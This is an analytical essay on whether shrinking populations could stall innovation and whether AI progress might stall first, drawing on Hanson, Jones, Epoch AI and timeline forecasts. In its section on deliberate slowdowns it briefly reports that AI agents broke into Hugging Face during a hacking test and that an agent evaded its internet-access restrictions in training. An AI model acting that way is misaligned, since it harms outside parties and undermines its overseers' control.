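The fertility figures assume 30-year generations and a replacement level of 2.1. Hanson's own figure for the slowest decline is 1.68, which fits a replacement level of 2.0 but is inconsistent with his other two figures.

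These totals count normal years' worth of innovation, not calendar dates. With a halving time of 60 years, the economy produces half of its remaining output in the first 60 years of decline, along with about 28 normal years' worth of innovation. The next 60 years add about 8 more, the 60 after that between 3 and 4, and all later years another 3. Innovation never stops completely, so a pause in Hanson's sense has no exact starting date.

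A reader of *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* similarly objected that a smaller economy would innovate more slowly but wouldn't stop. Hanson answered by comparing new activity with all past activity. In a growing economy, recent years always account for a substantial share of the total. In a shrinking economy, that share falls towards zero, and so does the percentage by which recent activity can increase what people already know.

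Hanson's and Jones's methods give similar results. If technology is growing by 1 per cent a year when the decline begins, Hanson's 43 more normal years would raise it by 54 per cent. With the same halving time of 60 years, Jones's formula gives a rise of 53 or 82 per cent for the two realistic pairs of values. Both methods add up activity as it shrinks and make progress depend on the total, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

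Hanson concludes that the world should expect at most a century's worth of further innovation, and perhaps only half that. This conclusion depends on an early population peak. If population peaks when the UN expects, two of the three cases exceed a century, as the last column shows.

Hanson's estimate also depends on his assumption that population switches suddenly from growth to decline. He notes that a gradual slowdown before the peak would mean less innovation than he calculates. But a gradual start to the decline, as on the UN's path after 2084, would mean more. Output might also keep rising after population peaks, because productivity would still be growing. A shrinking economy could lose some abilities. Hanson expects it to give up production methods that are profitable only at large scale, and to patch complicated systems at rising cost instead of rebuilding them.

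### How growth would start again

Hanson thinks innovation will return to its old speed only when the economy returns to its old size, which requires population to recover first. He doesn't expect mainstream societies to bring about that recovery. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that population will fall for several centuries, until insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews are numerous enough to reverse the decline. He compares them to the early Christians, who had many children and came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

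Jones cites research that found more than seven births per woman in one such group, ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. But a small group takes a long time to replace a large population, even if it grows quickly. Suppose fertile groups make up 1 per cent of humanity when the decline begins and double every 30 years, while everyone else halves every 60. The total population then falls to a low of 40 per cent of its peak after about 113 years and returns to its peak after about 195. If the groups start at 0.1 per cent, the low is 19 per cent of the peak and the recovery takes almost 300 years.

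These examples assume that the groups keep their birth rates and their members, which might become harder as the groups grow. Hanson has another reason to expect a long pause. Today, a group that rejects new technology falls behind its neighbours, but when there is little new technology to adopt, rejecting it puts a group at little disadvantage. The groups that eventually make up most of the population may therefore have no interest in research. A recovery in population would make a restart possible but not certain.

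The main exception is if human-level AI becomes cheap enough before the decline has gone too far, since it can then replace the missing workers and keep both the economy and innovation growing. Hanson called this only an "off chance", thought building such machines in time would be quite a challenge, and warned that deliberately slowing AI would make it harder. His scepticism needs separate support, because the population argument isn't evidence of how difficult AI is to build, and many forecasts now put human-level AI before even the earlier of the two population peaks.

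### Untapped talent and better institutions

The number of researchers can grow while total population falls. Jones notes that ideas spread between countries, so the population that matters is the combined population of the countries that produce them. Many people live in countries that produce few ideas now, and some of them would become researchers if they had the schools and laboratories. Hanson expects little from this, because Africa will be the last region with high fertility and he thinks innovation there is probably lower. But his view of African innovation largely reflects present conditions, which better schooling could change.

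Better institutions might have a similar effect. One reader of Hanson's forecast thinks that innovators with much better support could produce more than today's even if world population were only a tenth as large, and also thinks that, historically, innovation drove population growth more than the reverse. Hanson had already argued that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success.

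Hanson's formula can show how much either change would help. If research becomes m times as productive for a given size of economy, the formula becomes

T = D log₂(1 + mH/D).

If the population halves every 60 years, making research four times as productive from the start of the decline raises the remaining innovation from 43 to 83 normal years' worth. This could give people several more decades to find a way out. But each further doubling of productivity adds less than 24 years' worth, and the total stays finite. Research productivity would have to keep doubling every 60 years to offset the decline for as long as it lasted.

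Jones explains why education probably can't prevent a plateau. When every generation starts out knowing nothing and spends 16 years in school, abilities keep growing exponentially from one generation to the next only if schooling becomes steadily more effective. He knows of no evidence that it does, and without that trend, education raises people to a high but constant level. The replies about talent and institutions are therefore good reasons to expect a later plateau, but they don't show that people could avoid one while the population kept falling.

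### A recovery in birth rates

A recovery in fertility would remove the cause of the plateau. Yearly birth rates can make the decline in fertility look worse than it is, because they fall when women have children later, even if they end up having as many. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* therefore distinguishes the birth rate in a given year from the number of children that women born in the same period eventually have. According to passages reposted in Sawyer (2026), *New Paper*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound for this reason, but not much more unless society changes greatly.

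A small rebound wouldn't be enough. Raising fertility from 1.48 to 1.77 would double the halving time from 60 years to 120, but by Hanson's formula that would add only 19 normal years' worth of innovation. Ending the decline requires fertility of at least 2.1, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that pushes fertility towards that number. Jones similarly notes that having slightly more or fewer than two children makes no special difference to one couple, although for humanity it separates endless growth from a vanishing population.

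Policy could help raise birth rates. In the GovAI webinar, the economist Rachael Ngai pointed out that women do about three times as much housework and childcare as men, and doubted that childcare subsidies and maternity leave would be enough. She had more hope for services that take over work in the home, and for changes in what people expect of mothers. Hanson thinks large enough payments to parents would work and that governments could borrow the money, but he fears that elites would object to the effects on gender equality, late marriage and long schooling.

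Singapore may offer a partial test. Aris reports that the country's fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, from 1.24 a decade earlier. The government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. That is more than S$230,000 for each baby born in a year, though parents of older children presumably receive some of the money.

Waiting to raise birth rates could make a recovery harder. In another version of Jones's model, parents choose how many children to have because they love them, and ignore the ideas those children may give to everyone else. An ideal government would therefore want larger families than parents choose. But as population falls, the stock of knowledge per person keeps rising, and one more person's ideas add proportionally less to it. If the government waits too long, the extra ideas no longer justify the cost of more children,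 and even the ideal policy lets the population keep shrinking. This result depends on how Jones models people's preferences, and the model leaves out the fertile minorities that Hanson relies on.

### AI that replaces only part of research

AI may be able to do much, but not all, of a researcher's work. The remaining tasks would then limit progress, as in the wider economy. How much partial automation helps a shrinking population depends on whether the part of the work that needs humans stays fixed.

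Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research tasks, people do the rest, and each discovery needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If all the researchers move to the remaining tasks, research can become at most ten times as fast. If the population halves every 60 years, the modified formula then gives 113 normal years' worth of innovation after the decline begins, compared with 43 without AI. If AI does 99 per cent of the tasks, the figure is 191. AI would therefore delay the plateau for a very long time, but progress would still level off eventually, because the remaining tasks need people and the population keeps shrinking.

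The outcome changes if AI keeps taking over more of the work. If the share of tasks left to people halves every 60 years, as the population does, the same number of discoveries remains possible each year. Jones's model with a constant population then applies, and living standards keep rising, though more and more slowly. Faster automation could keep growth steady or speed it up. To prevent a plateau, AI therefore has to keep advancing after population peaks, but it doesn't have to replace every researcher before then.

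Machines that fully replaced human researchers would help even if ideas kept getting much harder to find. The economist Philip Trammell noted in the webinar that Bloom and colleagues' estimates seem to rule out an endless acceleration in the model discussed, but that machines able to do every research task could still raise the growth rate once. Preventing a plateau therefore requires much less than causing an explosion, because AI research would have to grow only fast enough to offset the falling population and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

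## A stall in AI progress before it can replace human research

AI can make up for a shrinking population only if it keeps improving until machines can do most research. Much of its recent improvement came from inputs that grew several-fold a year, and none of them can grow that fast for long. If their growth slows before machines can do most research, AI progress could stall for years or decades.

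### Computing power and chips

The computing power used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers have run more chips at once, bought better chips and trained for longer.

Longer training will probably be the first of these to run out. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, but runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, the leading developers' training runs will reach nine months around 2027, give or take two years. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

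The supply of chips is growing even more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips.

Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. From then on, they could hardly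 grow faster than the world supply. In November 2026, spending on computing was still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Electricity and data

AI uses little of the world's energy so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its consumption at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. The constraint on developers is the time it takes to get a site, permits and a large grid connection, and then to build. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years.

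The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The record for a single site had been doubling every seven months, but in an update that Backlist reposted, Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend after that.

Electricity could become a tighter limit by 2030. At OpenAI, power use tripled each year while computing power quadrupled, so each watt did about a third more computing every year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, growing computing power 2.5-fold a year would take nearly 1.9 times as much electricity each year. If AI drew 30 gigawatts in 2026, it would need about 370 in 2030. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that demand from data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by then. That projection is not an upper limit, but keeping up the present growth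 in computing would take more than twice as much power.

Text is the hardest input to expand, because people don't write faster when companies spend more. According to an essay on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*, developers will likely run out of natural text around the end of the decade. They can generate practice problems instead, but these work best where a computer can check the answers. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow AI less in mathematics and programming than in subjects where judging an answer requires an expert or a long experiment.

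### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the expansion. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that their capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year. After the first quarter, they planned to spend about $725 billion, 77 per cent more than in 2025.

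To see how long that pace could last, suppose gross world product is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms, inflation included. The four companies' spending reaches 5 per cent of it after

log(6/0.725) / log(1.77/1.05) ≈ 4 years.

| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
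| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion | 8.2% |

If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would make up a fifth of all investment in 2030, assuming the world invests about a quarter of its output. By 2036 they would be spending more than the world produces. So this growth has to end within a decade, and probably within about five years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

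Leading developers would reach this limit sooner if they tried to keep quadrupling their computing power every year after they could no longer increase their share of total spending. Chips deliver about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so total spending would then have to grow 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass 5 per cent of gross world product in about two years.

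Capital spending is already straining the four companies' finances. Over the 12 months to September 2026, they had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. When they reported these results, they lost about $900 billion in market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

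None of this means that spending is about to fall. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeds supply. The companies have told investors to expect more spending in 2027, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for that year. Even that would be a rise of roughly 60 per cent, slower than in 2026.

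Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money isn't the immediate limit. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided nearly all of the money, mostly because Broadcom and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders charged 8.5 per cent interest on the $4.5 billion they lent without such a promise, compared with 5.75 per cent with one.

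This is good evidence that a young company can borrow against future revenue during a boom, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a downturn, when lenders would doubt both the revenue and the guarantees. Google, one of the two guarantors, spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Slower growth in computing power would matter more if each increase also produced less capability. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that this was happening. He wrote that pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, had stopped producing large gains, and that companies had turned to two other uses of computing power. One is reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems with checkable answers. The other is inference, the computing a system does each time someone uses it, which increases when the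 system thinks for longer.

Ord compared inference and reinforcement learning using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

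Percentage points can mislead here because scores flatten near 0 and 100. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models test scores as logistic curves in capability, and on such a curve, going from 20 to 80 also takes about twice the gain in capability as going from 33 to 66.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training at first because companies did so little of it. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. By his rough estimate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take a million times the computing power and five years of the world's electricity. Companies could still use more computing power for inference, but they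 would have to pay for it each time the model was used.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", since companies could still afford roughly two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. He guessed that growth in computing power would then contribute perhaps half as much to progress as before. He also warned that benchmarks overstate recent progress, because companies train hardest on the kinds of task that benchmarks can test.

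Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million words and word fragments of output to score 27 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later.

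Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord estimated it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In one smaller experiment, a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as an older one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that the cost per task has risen partly because systems now take on larger tasks. A task that would take a person a week can cost more than one that would take an hour and still be worth the money.

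These replies are convincing about cost but less so about the frontier, because falling prices for existing capabilities don't show that new ones will arrive on time. The evidence from 2026 fits both sides. Epoch AI's capability index was still rising by 14 points a year in November, but Ord had expected little slowing by then. In the same month, Epoch AI tried six systems, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, which fits Ord's warning about benchmarks.

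### How far better algorithms could compensate

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms contribute about a threefold gain each year, and argues that capabilities would keep growing fast even if AI's share of the economy's investment stopped rising.

The table assumes that capability rises by one step whenever effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, grows tenfold.

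| Situation | Training compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Years per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 5-fold | 3-fold | 0.9 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Developers grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 |
| Spending stays flat, chips improve | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.5 |
| The same, with slower algorithmic progress | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.5 |
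| The same, with no algorithmic progress | 1.5-fold | none | 5.8 |

If algorithms keep improving at their current rate, flat spending would slow AI progress by a little less than half. A severe stall would require algorithms to improve more slowly too. That might happen, because researchers also need chips to test new methods.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match an existing capability. Developers who are catching up can train a small system on the answers of a larger one, a shortcut that isn't available at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks prices, which also fall when chips improve or sellers accept lower profits.

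The data are also thin. The study behind the 60-fold estimate bases some of its results on very few systems and leaves out company models whose training compute isn't publicly known, as its author concedes in the comments. The lower estimates are more relevant to a stall, because a stall depends on how fast the frontier moves.

AI itself could speed up the search for better algorithms. According to Globaia's summary, METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, and none to faster growth in training compute. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

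If AI help made algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, which is twice as fast on this scale, a step would take 0.9 years even with flat spending. That would cancel almost all of the slowdown. METR's estimate covers one company and a kind of task that suits AI, so this is closer to a best case than a forecast. Whether progress stalls depends on whether AI help grows fast enough to offset the slowdown in inputs.

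### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also choose to slow AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

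OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. But Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. The pauses seem to have caused delays of weeks or at most a few months.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a longer delay of "an extra year or two". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress at the frontier needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

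A practical objection to stopping is that others would catch up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that in hacking, the best downloadable systems trail the best closed ones by only six to seven months. If only the leaders stopped for a year, they could lose their lead and still delay the frontier by less than a year. But the followers learn partly from the leaders' systems, and some have far less hardware. The data centre Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

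A pause in training also doesn't stop chip production. If the total computing power of chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times as high after a two-year pause. Developers could then make up some of the lost time, so the pause might delay later systems by less than two years. A treaty that also limited chips could cause a longer delay, though better algorithms would gradually make those limits less effective.

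### How long each cause could last

Shortages of sites and electricity would probably last for years. They limit how fast companies can add computing power, but every new power station and grid connection stays in use.

A financial crash could do more damage, though better chips would offset some of it. If spending on chips halved, the reduced spending would buy as much computing power as the old budget did within 1.7 years, because performance per dollar doubles in that time. After a fall of 90 per cent, the recovery would take almost six years even if spending never rose again. Investors might stay away for longer than that, but AI companies already have customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026.

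The longest of these stalls would come from slow growth without a crash. According to the essay on *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. It would then take 20 to 25 years to repeat the increase of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's figures give a similar result, since computing power growing by 49 per cent a year takes four years to rise fivefold. This is the best argument for a stall of decades, but it is based only on computing power, and better algorithms would shorten the stall.

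AI progress could stall if present methods never produce a system that can choose research questions well or learn from a few examples. Researchers could then need any length of time to find a method that does. Once they found it, the stall could end abruptly, because they would already have plenty of hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million leading AI agents at once.

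In *Beyond the Plateau*, Willems expects a more permanent stall. He argues that transistors, solar panels and rocket engines are all close to physical limits, and calls a plateau inevitable. Those limits are real for particular devices, but he doesn't estimate how capable AI could become with existing devices. Human brains do research on about 20 watts, so physics alone doesn't rule out machines that can do research too.

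A stall could last centuries only if the search for better methods failed, most likely because the population was shrinking. A stall that began in 2027 and lasted 30 years would end around the time of the earlier projected population peak. If it lasted much longer, fewer and fewer people would be available to search for better methods.

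## Estimates of when a new growth phase could begin

Forecasts for the arrival of AI that could start a new growth phase range from 2027 to well into the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several such events, including the arrival of AI with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, and an effect on the physical world. A growth phase requires the whole economy to speed up, so it would probably begin some time after AI became capable of causing it.

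### Human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when most members of the institute's expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

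The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 per cent at around 2057. These figures are rough, because the medians of separate answers cannot necessarily be multiplied in this way.

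The same experts gave AI a 24 per cent chance of mattering as much as agriculture by 2040, and a further 11 per cent chance of mattering as much as the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 per cent chance of an impact on the scale of past growth phases, yet the experts put the chance of AGI by then at little more than 20 per cent. Either many of them think AI could transform the world without meeting the strict definition of AGI, or their answers are inconsistent.

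Small changes in a question's wording can shift the forecast dates by decades. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the 50 per cent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is better evidence about how people answer such questions than about AI.

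In late July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system has to pass for a human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a complicated model car, among other tests. It doesn't have to be able to do a person's job, which may explain part of the gap between this date and the panel's.

### Automated AI research

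The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is an "automated coder", which exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

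One reason was that METR's time horizons had grown faster than expected. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder must handle at 80 per cent reliability from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, the AI Futures Project added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u − 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, the time remaining is

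d log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The table shows how much the result depends on both numbers.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | If u − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | If u − 1 doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

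The lowest speed-up comes from a study by METR, which considered its result too pessimistic because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The highest comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The dates also depend on companies developing AI as fast as they technically can.

The forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed abruptly in November, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. The study found that scores on the company's internal capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group infers that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given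 less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

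Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubled pace of AI progress implies a much larger gain for researchers. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, which raises her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

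The evidence behind these forecasts is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative for its conclusions. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

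Lifland and his colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive, but the agreement among those methods is weaker support than it appears. Simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Those are the few histories in which AI already helped research unusually early, and they are the wrong ones to keep if METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

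Naam has better evidence for later dates. On real work inside AI companies, he finds that systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If real horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 33-fold in about 20 months, so the gap alone would not push the dates back far. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. This may partly reflect employees giving better systems messier work, but it is still evidence against inferring progress in research directly from a benchmark.

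Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Because so much depends on one company's redacted data, 2027 seems more like the early end of a plausible range than the middle.

### Faster economic growth

Economists who forecast growth itself expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 paper by Ezra Karger and colleagues, is the most relevant survey. It questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Klement in *How fast is AI going to develop?* The respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

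With moderate progress, all the groups expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth over the next five years. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4 per cent a year. Swedroe adds in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* that 61 per cent of the economists expected moderate or rapid progress, yet the median forecast for growth was 2.5 per cent. Most of them therefore expected AI to improve but doubted that the improvement would quickly raise output.

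The survey ended in February 2026, before much of the evidence about automated AI research appeared. That evidence might raise the chance of the rapid scenario, but it wouldn't by itself change what economists expect within it. In a smaller survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow from various accelerations in AI research. According to METR, people also disagree about the economic effects, with some expecting automated AI research to transform the economy and others sceptical of such dramatic effects.

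One public wager concerns only growth, specifically whether American output per person will rise at least 15 per cent above its previous peak in one year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20 per cent chance. These odds come from a single bet rather than a market, and people may bet differently if they expect money to matter less after a growth explosion. Still, 20 per cent is a high probability for growth far above that of any normal year.

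Bank forecasts for 2027 show no new growth phase. *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that large American banks expect the US economy to grow by 1.9 to 2.5 per cent that year, down from 2.6 per cent in 2026, because growth in AI investment is passing its peak. A Goldman Sachs economist expects the larger effects of AI on jobs no earlier than 2028. These forecasts treat AI mainly as company spending, so they would probably miss an early takeoff. Even if they are right, AI research could still accelerate in 2027, with the rest of the economy following years later.

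### How earlier dates have fared

In 1965, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his range has about four years left. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 is also unresolved. Good's forecast shows that early dates can be wrong, but with the other two still open, these older forecasts give little basis for correcting today's estimates.

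Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. By the time *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other members of the team had later medians, and the post suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Less than a year later, METR's findings suggested that lowering this estimate had been a mistake.

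Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

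AI can beat benchmark forecasts without discrediting a late date for human-level AI. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades because one trusts benchmarks less as a guide to real ability. Its example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Faster benchmark progress should change Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's. Evidence that AI speeds up actual research should change both, so the redactions in METR's report matter a great deal.

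These revisions also give a rough idea of how uncertain the estimates are. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report. A few months of disappointing progress could presumably move it back by as much.

### Why growth history says little about the date

Historical growth models also give dates, such as Hanson's range of 2067 to 2120, based on one way of counting, and Roodman's 2047. These calculations use no information about AI.

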